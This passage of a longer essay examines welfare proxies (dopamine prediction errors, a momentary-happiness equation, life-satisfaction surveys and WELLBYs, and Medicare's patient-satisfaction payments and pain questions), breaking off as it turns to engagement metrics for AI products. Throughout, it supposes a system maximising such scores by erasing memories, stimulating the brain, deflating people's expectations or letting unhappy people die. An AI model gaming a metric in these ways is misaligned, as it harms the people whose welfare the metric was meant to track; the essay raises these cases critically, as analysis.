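Here r is the reward that has just arrived. V(now) is the total future reward the animal expected a moment ago, and V(next) is what it expects from here on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

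Suppose that a drop of juice is worth 10 and that the monkey expects nothing after it, so V(next) is 0.

| Situation | r | V(now) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives unexpectedly | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Juice arrives, fully expected | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The monkey drinks the same juice in the first two cases, but the signal is 10 in one and 0 in the other. A machine that maximised this signal would therefore score nothing for providing a reliable supply of good things.

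Learning makes the machine's task even harder. Suppose that each day the monkey raises its expectation by half of the latest error. If it gets the same drop of juice every day, the signal is 10 on the first day, then 5, then 2.5, and the total never reaches 20. To keep the signal at 10, the machine would have to supply juice worth 10, then 15, then 20, increasing by 5 each day without end. Withholding juice to lower the monkey's expectations doesn't help, because the disappointment lowers the total by as much as the later surprises raise it. Random timing doesn't help either, because once the monkey has learned how often juice comes, every moment without it produces a small negative error, and these errors cancel out the surprises.

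An easier method is to lower expectations without causing disappointment. If the machine could erase the monkey's memory of the juice every night, each drop would score 10 forever. For a person, that might mean forgetting every night that she is married and discovering a loving husband at breakfast. An even easier method is to use an electrode or a drug that raises dopamine whatever the person was expecting.

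Berridge doubts that learned predictions explain everything dopamine does. In one experiment, rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water three times as salty as the ocean, and they shrank from the lever. Researchers then used drugs to deprive the rats of salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it before they had tasted salt again. If the lever's value came only from past experience, they should still have avoided it. Neither account of dopamine gives a reason to think that people with more of it live better lives.

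### An equation for momentary happiness

Prediction errors also appear in a formula for happiness. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a laboratory to make a series of choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. Every few rounds, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted this equation to the ratings:

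Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all the rounds j up to the current round t. CR is the amount the person received if she chose the certain option. If she gambled, EV is the average payout she could expect, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is how far the actual result was above or below that average. γ is a rate of forgetting, so recent rounds count for more than earlier ones. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how strongly CR, EV and RPE affect her, and w₀ is her baseline.

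In the laboratory sample, the equation accounted on average for about half of the variation in a person's ratings, which is impressive for such a simple formula. Recent expectations and surprises explained a player's happiness, but her total winnings did not. The researchers found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. However, the equation describes only changes in mood during a short gambling game. Everything else that matters to the player, such as her health and her friendships, is included in the constant w₀.

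Rutledge and colleagues used the equation to describe how mood changes. Suppose a system used it as an objective function instead, with invented weights of 0.4 on expectations and 0.7 on surprises. If a woman takes a gamble with an expected value of £8 and wins £10, the total is 0.4 × 8 plus 0.7 × 2, or 4.6. If the system had first convinced her that the gamble was worth only £2, the same £10 win would have produced a total of 0.4 × 2 plus 0.7 × 8, or 6.4.

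Rearranging the terms shows that the gamble contributes w₃ times the result plus (w₂ − w₃) times the expectation. The system therefore gains by lowering people's expectations if surprises have the larger weight, and by overpromising if expectations do. It gains nothing by misleading people only if the two weights are equal. An airline can lower expectations by adding half an hour to its scheduled flight times, so that more flights land "early" although no journey is any shorter.

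Managing expectations isn't always manipulative. A surgeon who truthfully warns a patient that recovery will be slow may spare him disappointment. But the equation has no term for truth, so it would give the surgeon a higher score for exaggerating.

### A perfect meter for liking

Most of these failures arise because dopamine and surprise are different from enjoyment. Neuroscientists have some idea of where in the brain an instrument might measure "liking" itself. Berridge describes small regions of the rat brain, which he calls hedonic hotspots, where injections of opioids and related chemicals double or triple "liking" reactions to sweetness. Dopamine has no such effect there. Each hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in rats and might be about a cubic centimetre in humans. A recent study, *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, maps another.

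Engineers would have to calibrate the instrument against what people say they feel. Because "liking" may be unconscious, a hedonist would also want it to register only pleasure that someone actually experiences. Even if engineers solved both problems, a system that maximised the reading would have little reason to provide concerts or good food, because it could stimulate the hotspots directly. The woman with the thalamic electrode might object that her stimulator had made her miserable, but people stimulated this way would really be enjoying themselves. A simple hedonist could not object to this, just as they could not object to the euphoria drug.

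The best-known argument against hedonism that involves brain stimulation is Robert Nozick's *experience machine*. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he describes a machine that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank so that she believes she is really writing a great novel or making a friend. She can choose two years of experiences at a time, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Others can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them.

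Nozick thought people would have good reasons to refuse. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* quotes him as saying that "we want to do certain things, and not only have the experience of them." He added that people want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not, and to have contact with something deeper than a man-made reality.

Nozick never claimed that the person in the tank could tell an action from a stimulation of the brain. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* objects that, for neuroscience, remembering one may be no different from remembering the other. But a father who wants his sick daughter to recover would not get what he wants from a perfect false memory of her recovery.

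Later experiments weakened the argument in another way. Nozick asked people to give up their present lives, and people often prefer to keep what they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by telling students that they had been living in an experience machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, or said that they were really rich artists, only about half chose to leave. When he said that they were really in prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay.

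The philosopher Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of people refused Nozick's original offer of life in an experience machine. He then asked others to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half of his life in such a machine, so that neither option was more familiar. Their answers split almost evenly.

These results suggest that part of the usual reluctance to plug in comes from attachment to the status quo. Most of De Brigard's students would have left the machine if contact with reality were all that mattered to them, and hardly any would have left for a life they knew nothing about if they cared only about pleasure or familiarity. The experiments weaken the common refusal as evidence against hedonism, but they don't show that hedonism is true. People can also be wrong about which life would be better for them. A system that maximised a perfect measure of "liking" would keep all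 the students plugged in, including those who asked to leave.

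## Happiness and life-satisfaction surveys

People can report what they think of their own lives, which cameras and electrodes cannot measure. Since 2011 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked a large sample of people in the UK, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The ONS also asks how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday (HM Treasury, *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal*, 2021).

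The Gallup World Poll, which covers most countries, uses a different question called the Cantril ladder. People imagine a ladder with rungs from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. They then say which rung they are on. People answer both questions by judging their lives as a whole. To measure feelings instead, researchers can prompt people during the day to record how they feel, or have them reconstruct the previous day in a diary and rate it.

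In *The measurement of wellbeing*, Plant (2019) makes the case for surveys on behalf of the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities. He thinks records of momentary feelings are the best measure of happiness. But a diary of those feelings takes about 40 minutes to complete and a life-satisfaction question takes about 30 seconds, so there is far more data on life satisfaction, and Plant recommends using it as a proxy for happiness. The two can diverge, since life satisfaction keeps rising with income even among the rich, whereas feelings improve with income only up to a threshold. Plant says it is unclear how often this would change a policymaker's priorities.

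### The case for asking, and a price in pounds

People's answers are fairly stable. When researchers ask the same people the same question again between a day and two weeks later, the two sets of answers typically have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People who say they are satisfied also smile more, and their friends rate them as happier. In a Finnish study, people with low life satisfaction were more likely to die by suicide over the next 20 years, even after researchers adjusted for other risk factors. This is stronger evidence than the smiling, which could come from wanting to make a good impression on an interviewer.

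The UK Treasury recommends valuing one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. This unit is called a WELLBY, short for "wellbeing-adjusted life year". If a trial finds that a programme raises participants' satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000, or £2,600 per person per year. According to *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, officials set the bottom of the range to fit the Treasury's existing value for a year of good health and took the top from research on how much people would pay for more life satisfaction.

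The economist Paul Frijters, who advised on the guidance, would give the WELLBY a larger role. In slides for the New Zealand Treasury, Frijters and Krekel (2022) present it as something for a government to maximise and say that it captures "(almost) everything" important to people. They put the score at which people are indifferent between living and not living at about 2, and report that the British Treasury uses 1. A year of good health, at a score of 8, is therefore worth 6 WELLBYs by their figure and 7 by the British Treasury's.

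By the same subtraction, a year at a score of 1 is worth −1 WELLBY if the threshold is 2. This hardly matters to an official comparing bus routes, but a system that maximised the total could raise it by letting people who score below the threshold die. Hibbard found a similar flaw in maximising average happiness.

### Two groups and three answers

Analysts assign numbers to the answers that survey respondents choose. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that the choice of numbers can determine which of two groups appears happier.

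Suppose a survey lets people answer "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". Everyone in group A chooses "pretty happy". In group B, 60% choose "not too happy" and 40% choose "very happy".

| Scores for the three answers | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1, 2, 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Group A ranks above group B under the first set of scores but below it under the last, even though the answers are the same. The right scores depend on how much better it is to be very happy than pretty happy, which the survey doesn't measure.

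An analyst can rank the groups without choosing scores, but only under strict conditions. Group A is certain to be happier on average only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. The last condition is needed because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy, so the "pretty happy" people in B might be happier than those in A. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (Bond and Lang, 2018) tests nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, and finds that the data never meet these conditions.

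Researchers usually assume instead that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this settles the ranking only if both curves have exactly the same spread. Let μ be a group's mean and σ its standard deviation, a measure of spread. An analyst can stretch the top of the scale by replacing each person's happiness h with e^(ch), where a larger c stretches it more. The group's new mean is

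exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. With c = 1, A's mean becomes e^1.5, or about 4.5, and B's becomes e^1.52, or about 4.6. B overtakes A once c exceeds about 0.91, because more of B's members are at the top, where the scale is stretched most. The resulting happiness distributions are less lopsided than the US income distribution, which Bond and Lang use as a reference point.

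### How uneven the steps would have to be

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that such reversals usually require people to use the scale in an implausible way. They show that new scores can reverse a comparison only if one group has more people than the other below some points on the scale and fewer below others. In the example, B has more people than A below "pretty happy" but fewer below "very happy". If B had more people below both points, no increasing set of scores could put it ahead.

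They reanalysed one of Bond and Lang's cases, the finding that Americans have not become happier as the country has grown richer. As income per person rose between 1973 and 2006, the share of "very happy" people fell about twice as fast as the share of "not too happy" people. With evenly spaced scores, average happiness therefore fell slightly. It would have risen only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the one from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

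Kaiser and Vendrik concede that a ratio of 2.11 may be plausible. They note that the rise would never be statistically significant, even if "pretty happy" and "very happy" had the same score. But the original fall was not significant either, so this case is weak evidence that survey findings are secure. Their analysis of a large German survey is more reassuring. For almost every variable of interest, such as standard demographic characteristics, a reversal was either impossible or required an implausible scale.

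Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to find out how people actually space the answers. They asked 1,127 people in the UK and the US to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to position a slider for each answer between the two ends so that the distances matched what they had meant. The sliders started in random positions, so that the display would not suggest even spacing. The researchers measured unevenness as

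C = (standard deviation of the gaps) ÷ (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.174 after corrections for careless answers. About 36% said they had wanted equal gaps, and hardly anyone had a C above 0.5. Kaiser and Lepinteur also had people rate their height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their actual heights, which gave a C of about 0.14.

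In the example with two groups, the scores 1, 2 and 3.5 make the groups tie. Those scores have a C of 0.2, which is about the average unevenness that the researchers found. The scores 1, 2 and 5 put Group B well ahead, but they have a C of 0.5, and almost no one reported spacing more uneven than that. The reversal for American incomes needs a C of about 0.36. These comparisons are rough, because the sliders covered eleven answers and people seem to space the answers less evenly when there are only three.

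Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. About 60% of them could change sign if the survey answers were given some other increasing set of scores, but only 25% could if the spacing between scores had to be plausibly uneven. Plausible scores reversed virtually none of the estimates that the papers' conclusions rested on and that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Uneven scales are therefore unlikely to explain a large study's finding that unemployment makes people less satisfied.

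### Three to four, and seven to eight

An objective function has to compare the sizes of effects as well as determine their signs. Kaiser and Lepinteur found these comparisons much less stable than the signs. Mildly uneven scales substantially changed their estimates of how much extra income would make up for being unemployed.

HM Treasury acknowledges that wellbeing studies typically assume that a rise in life satisfaction from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8. Suppose two programmes cost the same, and one moves 100 people from 3 to 4 while the other moves 90 people from 7 to 8. At £13,000 a point, the first is worth £1.3 million a year and the second £1.17 million, so a system that maximised WELLBYs would fund the first. But if the step from 7 to 8 is really 20% larger than the step from 3 to 4, the second programme does more good. A researcher who reported only the direction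 of the effects would be right on either assumption, because both programmes help people.

The studies also assume that a point on the scale represents the same amount of happiness for everybody. Wherever they had suitable data, Bond and Lang tested whether different groups report their happiness in the same way, and they rejected the assumption each time. Their test assumed that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one.

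Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and their co-authors have modelled some of the differences in how people use the scale as stretching or compressing it. They propose correcting for this by having everyone rate the same things. Suppose Ann and Ben read descriptions of two strangers' lives. Ann rates them 3 and 9, and Ben, who avoids extreme answers, rates them 5 and 7. Ann's ratings are six points apart and Ben's are two, so a statistician can multiply changes in Ben's scores by three. Without this correction, a system that maximised the total would favour Ann over Ben because she uses more of the scale.

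The correction works only if Ben rates his own life the way he rates strangers' lives. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite recent research by Benjamin and colleagues as evidence that the way a person uses scales is stable and carries over from one subject to another. Even so, Ben's ratings may differ from Ann's because he read the descriptions differently or actually saw less difference between the two lives.

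### Choosing the less satisfying life

Kimball and his co-authors also asked whether life satisfaction covers everything people want. In a 2012 study, he, Benjamin, Heffetz and Alex Rees-Jones gave people hypothetical choices and compared what they chose with what they thought would make them happier. According to *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law*, a post on Kimball's blog Supply Side Liberal, people were more likely to choose the higher-income option than to think it would increase their happiness or life satisfaction. For instance, a woman might take a well-paid job far from her friends even though she expects to be less satisfied than if she stayed.

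She isn't necessarily making a mistake, because she has predicted the effect on her satisfaction and decided that something else matters more, perhaps the money she could give her children. A desire theorist would conclude that the survey leaves out part of her welfare. A hedonist could reply that the survey measures her welfare correctly, and that she is sacrificing some of it for her children or choosing badly. The experiment can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what welfare is.

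The two methods can also value the same harm differently. The water company Anglian Water commissioned a study that matched flood records with ONS survey answers. Using its results, HM Treasury valued sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property, whereas a survey of what customers would pay to avoid it produced £101,500. The Treasury suggests the figures may differ because the first is based on floods people had experienced and the second on questions about reducing the risk of a hypothetical flood.

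Errors in how the survey weighs different goods matter more once a government tries to maximise the score. Suppose that £1 million of income support adds 10 units of welfare, measured by people's own preferences, but the survey registers only 4 of them. The same money spent on street festivals adds 6 units, of which the survey registers 5. Moving the money from income support to festivals raises the score by 1 and lowers welfare by 4. The score might have tracked welfare well before anyone used it to allocate money, because spending on the two tended to rise and fall together.

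Kimball and his co-authors worry about education and foreign aid as well as income support, because life satisfaction may give too little weight to the future and to people in other countries. In a reply to an article by Frijters, Richard Layard and others, they support collecting the data routinely but argue that the data are not yet ready to compete with traditional economic indicators. They would combine several questions into a broader index, though they acknowledge that it also has unsolved problems.

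The economist Christopher Barrington-Leigh, who advocates using life satisfaction to guide policy, accepts in *Life satisfaction and sustainability* (2021) that a society could be highly satisfied while running down the resources that future generations will need. He proposes that independent agencies set limits on material use and waste, and that governments pursue life satisfaction within those limits. This would deal with the best-known omission from life-satisfaction scores, the needs of future generations, but the agencies would have to decide how much to leave for those generations without using the scores.

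### Hoping for less

People who become disabled report a sharp fall in life satisfaction, then a partial recovery. Some of them learn new skills and find new pleasures, so their lives really improve. Others may only have lowered their standards, giving a 7 to a life they would once have given a 5.

Plant argues against the second explanation. If people were only changing how they use the scale, they should appear to adapt to everything, but they adapt to some misfortunes and not others, and less to severe disabilities than to milder ones. This is good evidence against a uniform shift in standards, but standards could shift more for some conditions than for others.

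A shift in standards makes the harm of disability harder for researchers to estimate. It also gives a system that maximises the satisfaction score an easy way to raise it. Suppose a woman's score is ten times her income divided by the income she hopes for. If she earns £30,000 and hopes for £40,000, she scores 7.5. A £2,000 rise would bring her to 8, but persuading her to hope for only £36,000 would bring her to 8.3 without making her any richer. The system would also direct help away from people who had already learned to expect little, because their scores would be high.

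Lowering aspirations, like managing expectations, isn't always a way of gaming the survey. A therapist may do a failed tennis player a lot of good by helping him stop longing for Wimbledon. Researchers have often observed adaptation, but a government that deliberately lowers aspirations to improve its score is still hypothetical.

Changing the order of the questions can also move the score. In the General Social Survey, the main source of American happiness data, the happiness question followed a question about the respondent's marriage in every year except 1972. This order may have made people think about their marriage when they answered. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers adjusted the data using experiments in which different respondents received different versions of the survey, and Bond and Lang used the adjusted data. The change in order is documented, and nothing suggests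 that anyone made it to raise the score.

An office could also raise a national happiness score by changing who answers the survey. The average rises if the unhappiest people are in hospital or prison when the interviewer calls, just as it does when Hibbard's machine lets the unhappiest person die. Any survey that misses unhappy people will overstate average happiness, but the deliberate use of this effect remains hypothetical.

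People who answer national surveys could also be pressured. A civil servant might give a safer answer if he suspected that his department could read it. At present, though, most respondents have little reason to lie, and few officials have much reason to make them. The WELLBY is harder to manipulate this way because analysts usually predict a project's effect from earlier studies, so coaching the people the project is meant to help would not improve the prediction. A department could still pick the studies with the most flattering results. The effects of tying money to survey scores are easier to see in American hospitals, whose payments depend partly on patients' answers.

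### A guide or a goal

Layard and Frijters argue that wellbeing should be the goal of government. Plant makes a narrower argument for using surveys. He considers two officials arguing about whether a health programme or a poverty programme adds more wellbeing. He compares them to two people guessing which of two oddly shaped jars holds more water. Once the officials agree on what wellbeing is, their disagreement is factual, and Plant thinks survey data should replace their guesses. He has a point, since the officials must compare the programmes somehow, and their own impressions have no scale.

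Agreeing on what wellbeing is may be the hardest part of measuring it. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova doubts that one conception suits every purpose, since doing well may mean something different for a child in care than for a dying patient. She also argues that statistical tests of a questionnaire cannot settle which conception it ought to measure. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer object to making a happiness score the target of policy. They expect governments to manipulate an official score and citizens to misreport their happiness to get the policies they want. They would use happiness research to inform public debate and improve political institutions, and leave the choice of policies to voters.

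In a 2019 Medical Xpress article, Bond also prefers to avoid a single summary score, which he calls "seductive" but usually not the best policy. His co-author Kevin Lang suggests watching indicators such as suicide, longevity and environmental damage. Governments would still have to decide how much of one to trade for another, but a minister would make that choice openly, whereas the weights in a life-satisfaction score depend on whatever respondents happened to have in mind.

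British practice falls well short of maximising WELLBYs. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's main guidance on spending decisions, also requires officials to weigh risks, effects on different groups, and benefits that they cannot express in money, and bars them from choosing projects on the ratio of benefits to costs alone. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update its wellbeing guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 version and announced no revision, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

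## Patient-satisfaction scores in American hospitals

The United States has gone further than Britain in paying for good survey answers. Since 2012, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has paid most hospitals partly according to how patients describe their stay in a national survey. The survey is the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched it in 2006 and has published hospitals' scores since 2008.

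About 3.1 million patients a year completed the survey between 2012 and 2016, according to CMS's *National Implementation of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* (2018). Most questions concern how often something happened, such as doctors listening carefully, rather than whether the patient was "satisfied". Patients also rate the hospital overall and say whether they would recommend it. The answers cover only a small part of a patient's welfare, but hospitals have a direct financial reason to raise their scores.

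CMS took precautions against gaming. Hospitals must survey patients every month, because they could temporarily improve their behaviour for an annual survey. They must choose patients at random and contact them between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge. CMS also adjusts the scores for differences between hospitals' patients, so a hospital should not gain by attracting people who are easy to please.

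### From answers to dollars

Medicare withholds 2% of its payments to participating hospitals and lets them earn incentive payments in return (Quality Reporting Center, 2023). The size of a hospital's incentive payment depends on a total score that includes death rates, costs and the HCAHPS patient survey, which makes up 25% of the score (CMS, *HCAHPS Fact Sheet*, 2024).

The survey part of the score runs from 0 to 100. Up to 80 points come from eight groups of questions, such as those about nurses. For each group, CMS compares the hospital's result with the national median and with the hospital's own result, both from two years earlier, and awards points for whichever comparison is more favourable. The other 20 points depend on the hospital's weakest group. In 2015, when the survey had a weight of 30%, the comparison with other hospitals accounted for 96% of the differences in survey scores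 among 3,152 hospitals, and improvement accounted for little, according to AJMC's *Payment tied to patient experience improvement benefits hospitals serving minority patients*.

The formula counts only the share of patients who choose the most favourable answer, which for most questions is "always". A hospital can therefore raise its score by improving a well-treated patient's answer from "usually" to "always", but not by improving a neglected patient's answer from "never" to "usually".

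Suppose Medicare owes a hospital $100 million a year for inpatient stays. It withholds $2 million, and the survey's 25% weight corresponds to $500,000 of that. One group of questions can earn the hospital 10 of the 100 survey points, or $50,000. If that group is the hospital's weakest, up to 30 points depend on it, or $150,000. These figures are only a guide, because a hospital with a high total score can earn back more than Medicare withheld.

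### The pain questions

One of the eight groups of questions used to be about pain. Patients said whether they had needed medicine for pain, then how often their pain was "well controlled" and how often staff did "everything they could" to help, according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*.

Many doctors worried that these questions rewarded them for prescribing opioids, which are strong, addictive painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. An opioid can relieve pain quickly and earn an "always", and a doctor who refuses to prescribe one for good medical reasons risks a "sometimes". If the patient becomes addicted, the worst of the harm may come months later, after the survey is over.

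In January 2016, a speaker in a CMS question-and-answer session called the effect of the pain questions on a hospital's overall payment "negligible" (Quality Reporting Center, 2016). The arithmetic above supports this, since $50,000 is 0.05% of the hospital's Medicare payments. But the scores can still matter a great deal to a doctor if her manager uses them to rank doctors or set bonuses.

CMS intends HCAHPS scores only for comparing whole hospitals, but knew managers might use them in other ways. In a 2018 proposal, it asked clinicians for examples of administrators using the results to compare individual clinicians (summarized by The Beryl Institute, 2023). It also asked whether it should introduce outside checks to confirm that hospitals were not using the survey to pressure clinicians into inappropriate care.

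By then CMS had taken the pain questions out of the payment formula, a change it proposed in July 2016 after the American Hospital Association (AHA) had urged it to suspend their use. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS proposes eliminating pain management from HCAHPS payment score* quotes the government's statement that many clinicians felt pressure to overprescribe, even though the questions had "a very limited connection" to the payments. Hospitals would still ask the questions and CMS would still publish the answers, according to AHA's *HHS proposes hospital VBP change, other actions combat opioid epidemic* (2016).

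CMS (2016) announced the final decision on 1 November, effective from the 2018 fiscal year. It said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions influenced prescribing, but that it wanted to remove any financial pressure clinicians might feel. It added that controlling pain was still an appropriate part of routine care.

CMS then changed the questions themselves, "out of an abundance of caution". From January 2018, hospitals asked patients how often staff had talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it (CMS, 2017). These questions are harder to game by prescribing opioids. A doctor could earn an "always" by discussing the pain every day and explaining why she would not prescribe an opioid.

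The new questions lasted less than two years. Some people told CMS that even these questions might pressure staff to prescribe, and a presidential commission on the opioid crisis recommended removing pain questions. The SUPPORT Act, an opioid law passed by Congress, also barred CMS from publishing the answers on its hospital comparison website, according to HFMA's *HCAHPS Changes Coming in Opioid Bill* (2018). In *Medicare Program* (2018), a final rule issued that November, CMS dropped the questions for patients discharged from October 2019 onwards and decided not to publish any of the answers already collected.

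CMS acted on a suspicion rather than a measurement of prescribing, and it was open about that in 2016. Its decision is therefore not evidence that hospitals gamed the score. The decision may still have been sensible, since needless opioid prescriptions can kill people and taking a question out of a formula does little harm.

### Satisfied patients and their death rates

The best-known evidence against patient satisfaction as a target comes from *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), a study of ordinary medical care. It used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Respondents said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined these answers into a satisfaction score and divided respondents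 into four groups by score. They then looked at the care people received in the following year and, for 36,428 of them, deaths over an average of 3.9 years.

The table compares the most satisfied group with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health, earlier use of care and other differences.

| Outcome | Most satisfied group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of any emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
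| Odds of any hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending on care | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

Fenton and his co-authors suggest that satisfied patients may get more unnecessary treatment, which harms some of them. Patients often ask for tests and drugs of little benefit, doctors often agree, and patients like doctors who agree. This would be a serious problem for anyone using satisfaction as an objective function, because a doctor could raise the score by giving patients treatment that harms them.

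However, the deaths are hard to explain this way. In a commentary published with the study, the physician Brenda Sirovich found it worrying that the difference in deaths was so much larger than the differences in more immediate outcomes, such as hospital admissions. The MetaFilter discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction* quotes her remarks. As a rough estimate, a 26% higher risk means about one extra death per hundred people, since about 3.8% of the people followed died. In the most satisfied group, about one more person per hundred was admitted to hospital in a year, or about four over the whole period if the gap lasted. About one in four of those extra admissions would have had to be fatal to explain the deaths. Unnecessary drugs and outpatient procedures could also account for some deaths, but probably not most of them.

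The risk also did not rise steadily with satisfaction. The two middle groups had estimated risks 8% and 2% higher than the least satisfied group, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Another possibility is that very ill people depend on their doctors and appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues reply that the most satisfied patients reported better health than the least satisfied, and that the difference in deaths grew to 44% when they left out the sickest patients. These findings make the explanation less likely but do not rule it out. The study's count of chronic diseases did not include cancer, for example, so it could miss a dying cancer patient who was grateful to an attentive doctor. The adjustments for spending and self-rated health would catch only some of these cases.

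Other research links satisfaction to better care. Critics of the study pointed to hospitals where higher satisfaction went with fewer inpatient deaths, and satisfied patients are more likely to follow their doctors' advice. These findings are also correlations. A well-run hospital may both please its patients and keep more of them alive, without either causing the other. Fenton and his co-authors cite a study of vulnerable older patients in which satisfaction was not associated with the technical quality of their care.

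Even if satisfied patients do receive more harmful treatment, the study cannot show what happens when Medicare pays for satisfaction. Its respondents described their doctors in general, not a hospital stay, and they did so years before HCAHPS affected any payment. In terms of Goodhart's law, the study assesses the measure before it became a target.

### What a test of the payments would need

Some of the research that Fenton and his co-authors cite comes closer to showing the feared gaming. Doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain, which usually bring little or no benefit. This is also a correlation, and doctors who accept such contracts may differ in other ways. In a randomised trial, patients' requests for advertised antidepressants influenced what doctors prescribed. The trial is stronger evidence that doctors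 give way to patients, but it did not vary whether the doctors stood to gain from a good score.

Doctors can also satisfy patients without giving them what they ask for, by taking their concerns seriously and explaining the decision. But this takes longer than writing a prescription. If a hospital wants higher scores but gives doctors no more time with each patient, prescribing becomes the easier way to get them.

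Researchers could test whether the payments increased opioid prescribing by comparing hospitals inside and outside the scheme. Medicare excludes critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, so their prescribing could serve as a baseline. If the pain questions had an effect, prescribing should have risen faster in the participating hospitals after 2012 and fallen faster once the questions stopped counting. A before-and-after comparison alone would not be enough, because doctors everywhere were under pressure to prescribe fewer opioids by 2016. Small rural hospitals treat different patients, however, so comparing them with participating hospitals would still leave some doubt.

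CMS's remark about "no empirical evidence" doesn't settle the matter either, because it could mean that good studies had found no effect or that few researchers had looked for one. On this evidence, the claim that hospitals raised their pain scores by overprescribing is plausible but unproven. The incentive existed, and many clinicians said they felt it.

### A score without pain

CMS revised the survey again for patients discharged from January 2025 onwards. It added eight questions and removed five, leaving 32, according to CMS's *What's New*. The new questions cover matters such as whether patients could rest and whether staff coordinated their care. None of the eleven measures CMS publishes from the survey is about pain. CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* lists nine measures that will count towards payment in the 2030 fiscal year, and none of those is about pain either.

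Removing the pain questions left some reasons to overprescribe. Patients still rate the hospital overall, and that rating affects payment. A patient who wanted oxycodone and didn't get it can give the hospital a 3 out of 10, which hurts its score as a bad answer about pain once did. Hospitals can also add up to twelve questions of their own, including questions about pain. CMS neither reviews these questions nor receives the answers, so it would not know if a manager used the answers to judge doctors.

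Pain relief matters to almost every hospital patient. With the pain questions removed, however, a hospital that neglects it loses money only if patients give it lower scores on other questions. That might make some hospitals less careful about pain, but the national survey can no longer show whether it has, because it stopped asking about pain in 2019.

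## User approval and engagement in AI products

A technology company can see what a user does within seconds and change what she sees next, whereas a hospital must wait at least two days after discharge to survey a patient. Social media companies measure engagement through clicks, comments, shares and the time people spend on each post. Chatbot companies also collect explicit approval or disapproval, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT.

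Approval and engagement signals are cheap to collect and constantly available, and they come from users, so engineers don't have to decide what is good for anyone. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, partly because survey answers may not predict behaviour. A woman who opens an app every morning presumably gets something out of it, but she may also open it from habit, or because something in it annoyed her the night before.

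### How a feed turns clicks into a ranking

A feed algorithm decides which posts to show a user and in what order. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe the version that Twitter used in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether the user would retweet it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. An algorithm of this kind combines its predictions into a score:

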